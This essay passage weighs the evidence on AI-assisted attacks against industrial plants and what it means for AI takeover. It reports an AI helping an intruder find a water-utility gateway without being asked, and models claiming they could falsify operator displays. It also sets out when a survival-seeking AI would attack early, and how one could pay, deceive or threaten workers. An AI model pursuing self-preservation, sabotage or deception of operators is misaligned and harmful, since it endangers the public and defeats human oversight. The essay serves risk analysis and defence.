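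The office part of Cooling Tower stopped the April models. Models have since become much better at attacking office networks, so GPT-6.2 Astra would probably finish Cooling Tower more often than Mythos Preview did. But Zero Energy has no pumps or valves, so it doesn't show what the newer models would do with them.

### Booz Allen's model factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The laboratory stands in for a factory and has hundreds of IT and OT devices, including working controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robot arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models met all eight objectives the company set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In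 the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) dates the study to 6 October 2026 and calls the findings preliminary. Booz Allen used two leading models, which it did not name. Its staff gave them the network's boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

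Parts of the test give some evidence of whether the models understood what they had reached. One recognised that a protective relay was critical to safety and worked out a possible way to interfere with it. Another mapped the robot arm's protected zones and limits of motion before moving it. In the SCADA test, a model changed the wrong version of the operators' display, noticed that nothing had happened, and found the right one. It also found that a single gateway could reach 14 industrial devices, including every controller it had identified.

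That model said it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that the model was describing what it thought it could do, and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived by false measurements.

The laboratory's firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way. An objective counted as met even if the first attempt failed, so a score of eight out of eight does not mean that every attempt worked.

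Human approval was a sensible precaution, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Because a person looked at each risky action before the equipment moved, the test doesn't show how often an unsupervised model would have tripped the plant by accident, as Triton's makers did, or damaged the arm.

Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the factory, and nobody has independently repeated the test. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells industrial security services. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes a product that plants false leads for AI attackers to follow, which the company launched alongside another of its reports on such attackers. The results still count as evidence, because whether a robot arm moved is directly observable, but they may not apply to factories that Booz Allen did not build.

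### Frenos's attack plans

Frenos, a company that sells security to industrial operators, tested how ten AI models plan attacks on industrial systems of the kind used in water treatment and electricity distribution. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs.

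According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions available and the goal, so the models did not have to find a target or get into it. Each model had to put the actions in an order that would work, and the researchers checked whether its plan would have reached the goal in the simulation.

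Three of the six frontier (most capable) models succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of their planning attempts. The other three succeeded in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent. Among the four models that anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the weaker three frontier models were older, worse at planning, or more inclined to refuse.

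Headlines used the 90 per cent figure. But a model given a list of possible actions and a clear goal already has much of the process knowledge, because somebody had to decide which actions matter and what they do to the plant. Even with this help, some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the model did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown that AI could choose a target and attack it without human direction.

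| Test | What the models started with | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Access to a small, undefended network | Finishing a simulated seven-step attack | 3 of 10 attempts, by the newer Mythos Preview |
| Booz Allen | The network's boundaries, and people to approve risky actions | Meeting a set objective, such as moving the robot arm | Eight of eight objectives |
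| Frenos | The target, the access, the possible actions and the goal | A plan that would reach the goal in simulation | About 90 per cent for the best three of ten models |

### A water utility in Monterrey

AI has so far achieved less in real intrusions than in the laboratory. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from commercial AI models. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to examine the part concerning the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

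Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. After the intruder got into the utility's office network in January, Claude searched the network and found a server that passes data between the office and the industrial equipment. The intruder had not asked about industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them, but Claude identified the server's function, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. Its attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls.

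Claude's contribution was to notice something the intruder might well have missed. That took more skill than breaking a password but much less than understanding how a pumping station behaves. Nobody got through the gateway, so the case doesn't show what Claude would have done with the pumps.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, announced a joint warning that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). Controllers made by Siemens, a German manufacturer, are common in factories, waterworks and power plants. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who look for poorly protected controllers, test their scripts against particular models, and disguise the scripts as ordinary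 monitoring tools.

The agencies think the attackers are preparing to disrupt plants later. They list equipment damage and accidents among the possible results, but Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* reports that the activity has been mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destruction. Siemens told the trade magazine Smart Industry that the warning describes no new vulnerabilities (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*). The attackers were using new techniques against controllers that their owners had set up or run insecurely. The agencies write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working scripts, but they don't quantify the reduction.

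Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology list a suspected Iranian group that has disrupted industrial controls and used GPT models to study controllers, according to Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025). They found few explicit reports of AI in attacks on the energy sector, but warned that this might be due to under-reporting. Nobody has publicly attributed the 2026 attacks on water utilities in at least seven American states, or the one on the British gas plant, to AI.

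### Does AI supply the missing knowledge?

Dragos concludes that current AI models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. It also reports that AI reduced the time and skill the Monterrey intruder needed, and that tools that would once have taken days or weeks to develop now take hours. These findings are compatible because the first compares AI with a skilled human attacker, and the barrier to destruction has always been that few attackers have the skills. An unskilled intruder therefore gains a great deal by getting an expert's ordinary knowledge from a model.

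Dragos reports that AI brings no new industrial capability and that attackers are not yet using it to take over and disrupt infrastructure autonomously. These findings are more credible because Dragos sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, and so has a commercial reason to overstate the threat.

The evidence that AI models can replace human skill varies across Langner's three layers. It is strong and getting stronger for the IT layer, and reasonably good for the control system layer. Claude identified an industrial gateway without being told to look for one, Booz Allen's models commanded real controllers, and someone is using AI to write scripts for Siemens equipment. The evidence is thin for the physical layer, where machines break, because none of these tests or attacks required a model to wreck anything.

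Some physical knowledge is general, and a model has probably learned it from manuals and textbooks. Whoever destroyed the Israeli food producer's compressors apparently needed a competent refrigeration engineer's knowledge. A model that could recognise a protective relay in Booz Allen's laboratory may well know that much about compressors. Other knowledge is specific to one plant, such as how fast its glue thickens or how its relief system responds, and a model can learn it only from people, records or the plant itself. Booz Allen's robot arm is an intermediate case, because the model could map the arm's limits by itself.

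AI that improves intruders' break-in skills can lead to more destruction even if it teaches them nothing about machinery. Suppose 100 unskilled intruders each attack one plant, and ten reach the controls. Each of the ten can stop the plant and has a 20 per cent chance of wrecking something, so there are ten stoppages, two of them with wreckage. If AI gets 60 intruders to the controls and changes nothing else, there are 60 stoppages, 12 of them with wreckage. If AI also raises the chance of wrecking something to 50 per cent, 30 of the 60 stoppages involve wreckage.

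The real starting values are unknown and these figures are invented, but they show that Dragos's finding is less reassuring than it first appears. Damage rises sixfold in the first step, although each intruder who gets in knows no more about machinery than before.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, had Claude reconstruct attacks on a physical model of a water-treatment plant to improve defences. They estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. But they already knew the plant and had built software tools to help Claude act on its network. An intruder at an unfamiliar waterworks might save as much time on the scripts but still have to observe the plant to learn how water moves through it.

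AI therefore probably already supplies enough knowledge to help unskilled people stop poorly protected plants. It may also supply enough to wreck common machines with well-known weaknesses, but nobody has demonstrated this publicly. There is no good evidence yet that it can supply what Stuxnet's makers knew about one particular plant, or what Triton's makers would have needed to know about the Saudi process to damage it.

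### No test asked for a product

These tests can't directly measure the asymmetry between sabotage and productive use, because they score whether an AI can reach equipment, move it or plan an attack on it, but not whether it can make anything. In Booz Allen's test, the arm moved but did not have to pick up a part and put it in the right place. Tests of AI running plants with the owner's consent do score output, but they give the model access, so they don't show whether it could gain access on its own.

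To be useful, a plant's output must also be something buyers will accept. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory whose machines are undamaged after an intrusion but whose temperature, pressure and inspection records can't be trusted. Buyers might refuse everything in the warehouse. An intruder could cause this loss without even stopping the line, and anyone selling goods from a hijacked plant would have to overcome the same doubts.

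A laboratory like Booz Allen's could run the missing test. It could give one model the same access each time and ask it to stop the line, break a replaceable part, make the line's usual product, and then make a different product. Independent judges would inspect the products and count the failures. The result would depend heavily on whether laboratory staff loaded materials and changed tools for the model. If they did so whenever it asked, the test would measure the model's process knowledge. Without that help, the model might fail to make the different product however much it knew.

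## What the asymmetry implies for AI takeover and for damage caused by AI

Arguments about AI disasters often conflate three claims. The first is that AI could cause mass damage, such as a pandemic or a continent-wide blackout. The second is that AI could gain control, so that people could no longer overrule it or switch it off. The third is that AI could become self-sufficient, keeping its chips, power stations and supply lines going without people.

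The asymmetry between sabotage and productive use makes mass damage more plausible, since an AI might be able to stop many plants without being able to run one. It makes an AI's self-sufficiency less plausible, at least for now, because a data centre depends on power stations, mines, chip factories and repair crews, and the AI would have to get useful output from all of them. The asymmetry matters much less to whether an AI could take control, because rulers have always depended on farmers and builders whose work they couldn't do themselves.

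Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. The comparison works well for damage. But the people on the other planet would have their own farms and power stations, while the AIs would depend on the power stations they were attacking.

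Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists what AI would have to get much better at, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Running a factory is not on the list, which makes sense if an AI could gain control while people still did the work.

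### Why killing everyone early would be suicide

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a reply on its blog accepting that people could lose this way but arguing that the AI would not win, because the attack would also destroy what keeps the AI running.

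Chips need electricity, and people operate the power stations, replace worn parts and make the replacements. The chips last about five to seven years. As with Taiwan's factories, making new ones depends on a few companies at each stage of production, whose engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it has a strong reason to keep these people alive until it can do their work.

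A very capable AI might work out how to do all of it alone. But AI Impacts argues that it could be confident of this only after testing itself, and that people could spot such tests. An AI making chips or maintaining its own grid would be much easier to notice than an AI lying about its goals. Robots with good hands wouldn't remove the need for testing, because making a chip also takes know-how that most people with good hands lack.

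If the argument is right, a careful AI would wait. It offers no protection once the AI has passed its tests.

A reader who commented on the post complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses partial solutions. Waiting is also dangerous for the AI, because people might switch it off or build a rival in the meantime. An AI that cared only about its own survival would attack early if

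chance of rebuilding in time > chance of surviving the wait

An AI that gave itself a 10 per cent chance of rebuilding would wait unless it thought people were more than 90 per cent likely to stop it first. If it expected them to switch it off tomorrow, it might take the gamble. The suicide argument is therefore weakest in a crisis, when people are closest to stopping it.

### RAND's study of extinction

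The American research organisation RAND reached a related conclusion in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

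RAND considered three ways an AI might cause human extinction. Even if the AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would survive. Pathogens were harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third method was to heat the planet with industrial greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. RAND considered a few hundred million tonnes enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

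The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the four capabilities that RAND thinks an AI would need:

- It must have human extinction as its objective.
- It must be able to work through key cyber-physical systems, meaning equipment that computers control.
- It must be able to survive and operate without people to maintain it.
- It must be able to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid detection.

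Vermeer says an AI missing even one of these would fail, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

RAND includes survival for a different reason than AI Impacts does. AI Impacts argues that an AI would not want to destroy its own support. RAND argues that an AI that did so could not kill everyone, because the power would fail before it had found all the survivors. In the pandemic scenario, RAND expects that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The first argument would not apply to an AI that didn't care about its own survival, but the second still would.

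The three methods differ in how much production they require. Warheads already exist, so firing them is more like opening a circuit breaker than running a factory. RAND found that this method would kill enormous numbers of people but not everyone. Chemical plants would have to make hundreds of megatons of the gases without inspectors noticing. The AI would therefore have to commandeer production on a vast scale, unless it could get the owners to make the gases willingly. So the asymmetry is a better reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction than to doubt that it would cause a catastrophe.

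In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that RAND measured the wrong thing, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. Once an AI had control, the Observatory says, it could cause extinction slowly and by any means.

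The objection holds against anyone who uses RAND's report to dismiss loss of control, which RAND did not study. But Dutch people kept running the farms, trains and power stations under occupation, much as Zaporizhzhia's operators kept their plant running for six months. The Dutch example shows that control can take little effort when the population stays at work, but it doesn't show how an AI could become self-sufficient.

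### Robots before extinction

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that an AI could kill everybody and itself without any robots, or rule the world without them by enslaving people. But to rule a world without people, it would need robots that could keep everything going.

Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this problem with nanotechnology, microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. They would be quick to make and hard to see. The essay's scenario assumes such machines are impossible. The AI instead secretly takes over one country through human puppets, uses that country's industry to make robots that make more robots, and only then attacks the rest of the world.

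The essay gives no calculation for its guess that building the robots might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. A year seems short, given that Jaguar Land Rover needed about ten weeks to return to normal output after its cyberattack, with its factories, staff and suppliers all still in place. The essay also concedes that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the present world economy, and that enemies could see ordinary robot factories and bomb them before they were finished.

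Estimates of how long human labour will remain essential vary widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, defines AI as self-sufficient if the AI population could keep growing even if a plague killed all humans. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, thinks it could take 50 years or longer and points to slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

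An AI's dependence on people need not end all at once. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers whether AI could build its own industry in space, calls dependence on human-controlled resources "neither binary nor permanent". It estimates that a mostly machine-run industry off Earth is several decades to a century away. On Earth, an AI might learn to repair its own power lines long before it could make a chip. Each such step would make killing people a little less suicidal for the AI, so the argument that dependence would deter it should weaken gradually.

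### Chips for years, electricity for a day

An AI that attacked early would not need to make chips right away, because existing chips would keep working for years while it learned to replace them. This is a good reply to the part of the suicide argument about chips, but other supplies would run out much sooner.

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* is a careful answer to a joke question from a reader of The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column. SDStaff Una, who wrote it, had spent months in power station control rooms.

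| Power station | If everyone suddenly vanished | If a crew had time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days of coal on site, perhaps six months at lower output |
| Gas | One to three days of pipeline pressure, possibly less | Little or no gas stored on site |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

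When one power station fails, it also brings down others. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24 hours, and that few abandoned sites would still be supplying power after a week. National Geographic reports that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours without a continuous supply of fuel.

If an AI's chips last five to seven years but the grid lasts one day, the electricity fails about 1,800 to 2,600 times sooner than the chips wear out. An AI that had planned around the life of its chips would have overestimated how long it could run.

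Una's figures are old, from a time when coal supplied about half of American electricity, and, more seriously, they assume an empty control room. Una estimates that a coal plant operator must respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. An AI with access to the controls could do some of this work, as language models did in the simulated acetone plant. But with only a screen, it could not push coal onto a conveyor with a bulldozer or replace a burst pipe.

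An AI that controlled the grid's software would therefore probably last longer than a day. It could cut off cities to save power for its data centres, and if those were near a large dam, it might have weeks or months before something broke. It could do without the grid if somebody had already connected the data centres to solar panels and batteries.

How long an AI could run on existing chips also depends on its size. Suppose it needs only a tenth of the world's chips and keeps the rest switched off as spares. If each working chip lasts six years and the spares don't age, the stock lasts about 60 years, compared with six for an AI that needs every chip. Both figures are simplified, since chips fail at different times and somebody would have to collect and fit the spares. Without robots, the AI would last only until the first important repair. But a small AI powered by a nearby dam, with a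 few capable robots, could plausibly rely on what people had left behind while it learned to make more.

### An AI with short-term goals or a poor grasp of its needs

The suicide argument assumes an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts replies that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power or kill anyone, since control over the world is mainly useful for pursuing long-term goals.

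That reply is fair for power-seeking AI, but an AI could cause harm for other reasons. A person might instruct it to, or it might pursue a narrow aim for a week and not care what happened afterwards. AI Impacts itself notes that some people commit murder-suicide and says the possibility of an AI doing something similar still deserves attention.

An AI could also want to survive but misjudge what it needs. An AI capable of defeating humanity would surely know that it runs on electricity, but it might not know about every specialised lubricant and unwritten repair trick. Its own tests might not reveal the gap, because a test an AI writes can contain the same error as its plan, as happened in one of the controller experiments.

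Dependence on people restrains an AI only if the AI knows about it. Defenders of the suicide argument can say that an AI careless enough to overlook this dependence would probably fail before it became dangerous. Perhaps it would, but it could also kill people before discovering its mistake.

### Paying, deceiving or threatening people

An AI could keep workers in their jobs instead of replacing them. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be hard, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries and have different loyalties.

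Getting workers to cooperate seems easier if the AI pays them. A company that buys chips doesn't have to win over every engineer who makes them, and most of those engineers never learn who the customer is. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI systems designing the first advanced robots and managing the human workers who build them. Those workers, perhaps well paid, would be helping to end the AI's dependence on people.

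Threats could work for a while, as ransomware extortion has shown, but they have to continue for as long as the work does. An AI with enough process knowledge might supervise unwilling experts better than an occupying army would, because it could check their work itself.

All three methods need people to be alive, healthy and supplied with food and power. They are good reasons to doubt that an AI must be self-sufficient before it can gain control. They don't make it any safer for the AI to kill everyone early, and the workers can still find out what they are working for and stop.

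### Handing over the plants willingly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argues in *Takeover Not Required* that AI would not need to seize control. According to the essay, people will put AI in charge of the economy and infrastructure because it works better, and will miss the chance to take control back.

The essay gives the example of two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team check every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI blindly and makes far more money because it can trade far more often, so firms that insist on understanding their AI lose to firms that don't. An AI capable enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy, since people give the most work to the most capable system.

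Switching the AI off then does harm. A hospital that saves a hundred extra patients a week with AI would lose them if it went back to its old methods. People are also slow to agree to a shutdown. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A deliberate shutdown could also kill people. MIRI puts the deaths in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States at up to 90, and those in the Texas grid failure of 2021 at about 700.

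Other accounts describe the same mechanism. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that adopt AI to keep up with competitors, then need more AI to keep pace with the AI they already have, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts a gradual loss of control.

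The strongest objection to relying on the asymmetry is that it applies only to intruders. An AI that the owner has installed, like the one at Yokkaichi, doesn't have to commandeer the plant.

MIRI goes too far when it calls "we can just shut it down" a made-up option. Colonial and Jaguar Land Rover both halted their own operations to contain an intrusion, so owners do sometimes accept very large losses. But both companies faced an obvious attacker, and neither had to persuade other countries to stop too. If people slowly lost control of a useful system, it would be much less clear when to act.

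People would still have one advantage after a handover. If the AI ran the control rooms while human crews did the repairs, the crews could refuse to work. This threat would weaken as robots got better at repairs, and carrying it out would black out the crews' own homes.

### Damage without takeover

An AI can do great harm even if it doesn't want to outlive humanity or isn't able to. The most familiar way this could happen is through human misuse. A government or criminal who uses AI to attack a country's water or power supplies provides the motive. The suicide argument doesn't apply to such attackers, because they don't care whether the AI survives and can live far from the damage themselves.

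An AI's dependence on human labour does little to deter it from attacking on its own, unless the attack is worldwide. A blackout in one country doesn't threaten an AI whose chips are in another. An AI could accept a regional disaster, or find it useful to threaten one, while still depending completely on human labour everywhere else.

AI could cause damage by mistake. Vermeer is confident that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take sustained effort against people trying to stop it, but smaller disasters would take much less. In simulated factories, controller programs written by AI often broke safety rules on the hard tasks. Interlocks and safety systems would catch many such mistakes in a real plant, but some plants, like the German steel mill, can't be stopped quickly and safely. If many plants relied on the same AI model, the same mistake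 could also appear in all of them at once, which rarely happens when tired operators make mistakes.

Harm could even come from an economy working as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Firms that earned little from human customers might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive, so people could lose their water supply without anyone attacking a waterworks.

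### Safeguards against sabotage

People can protect a plant against sabotage by keeping some of it outside software control. Local manual control kept Ukraine's blackouts short. Plants that can be run manually should also keep the drawings, spare controllers and offline copies of programs that a crew would need.

Physical damage is the more serious danger, and plants can guard against it with separate safety systems that are kept off the ordinary control network and backed up by devices with no software. These systems don't keep production going, but stored water, fuel or finished goods help make up for lost output, as do neighbouring plants that don't run on the same AI.

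Manual control is useful only if someone remembers how to run the plant by hand. Colonial was already losing such people to retirement, and a plant where an AI performs well for years would have even fewer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for changing over, so that switching off an AI is less disruptive. Operators could run a plant without its AI for one shift a month and record what went wrong. The owner would lose some output, but would learn before an emergency whether the plant could still run without the AI.

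The same drill guards against the gradual handover that MIRI describes, because people are more likely to switch off a system if they have recently managed without it.

### Safeguards against productive takeover

Manual control does little against an AI that keeps a plant running normally while diverting what it makes, because the workers might see nothing wrong. But production needs inputs that leave records, so people guarding against diversion should track what the plant orders, receives, ships and rebuilds. They should ask about any unexplained chemical delivery, new tooling that no customer asked for, or power line to an unfamiliar building.

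Those checks work only if the people making them don't rely entirely on the AI's own records. Somebody should count the drums in the warehouse and compare the count with the invoices. Large physical changes should need approval from a person who has visited the site and doesn't take instructions from the system that proposed the changes. Suppliers of chips, robots and chemicals can ask who the customer is, as some already do, because an AI that can't take over a factory may try to order from one instead.

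Such checks would work best against an intruder and worst against an AI whose expansion has been approved. A company that builds a robot factory on its AI's advice leaves the same trail as any other company building one. Inspectors would then have to judge whether people could still stop the factory and do without it, which is harder than checking that the order was genuine. Data centres are also a weak spot, since an intruder can put their computers to new use without ordering anything.

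Physical evidence is valuable partly because the evidence from testing and monitoring AI models is poor. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments have no common framework for recognising the warning signs, and that detection relies mainly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently when somebody is testing it, but it would have more trouble hiding a chip factory.

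Remote shutdown switches, like the one ASML reportedly has for its machines in Taiwan, could stop a plant or robot fleet that an AI had taken over. They would also give a saboteur a single target. A switch that a person has to operate on site is slower, and useless if nobody can get there, but an intruder on the network can't trigger it.
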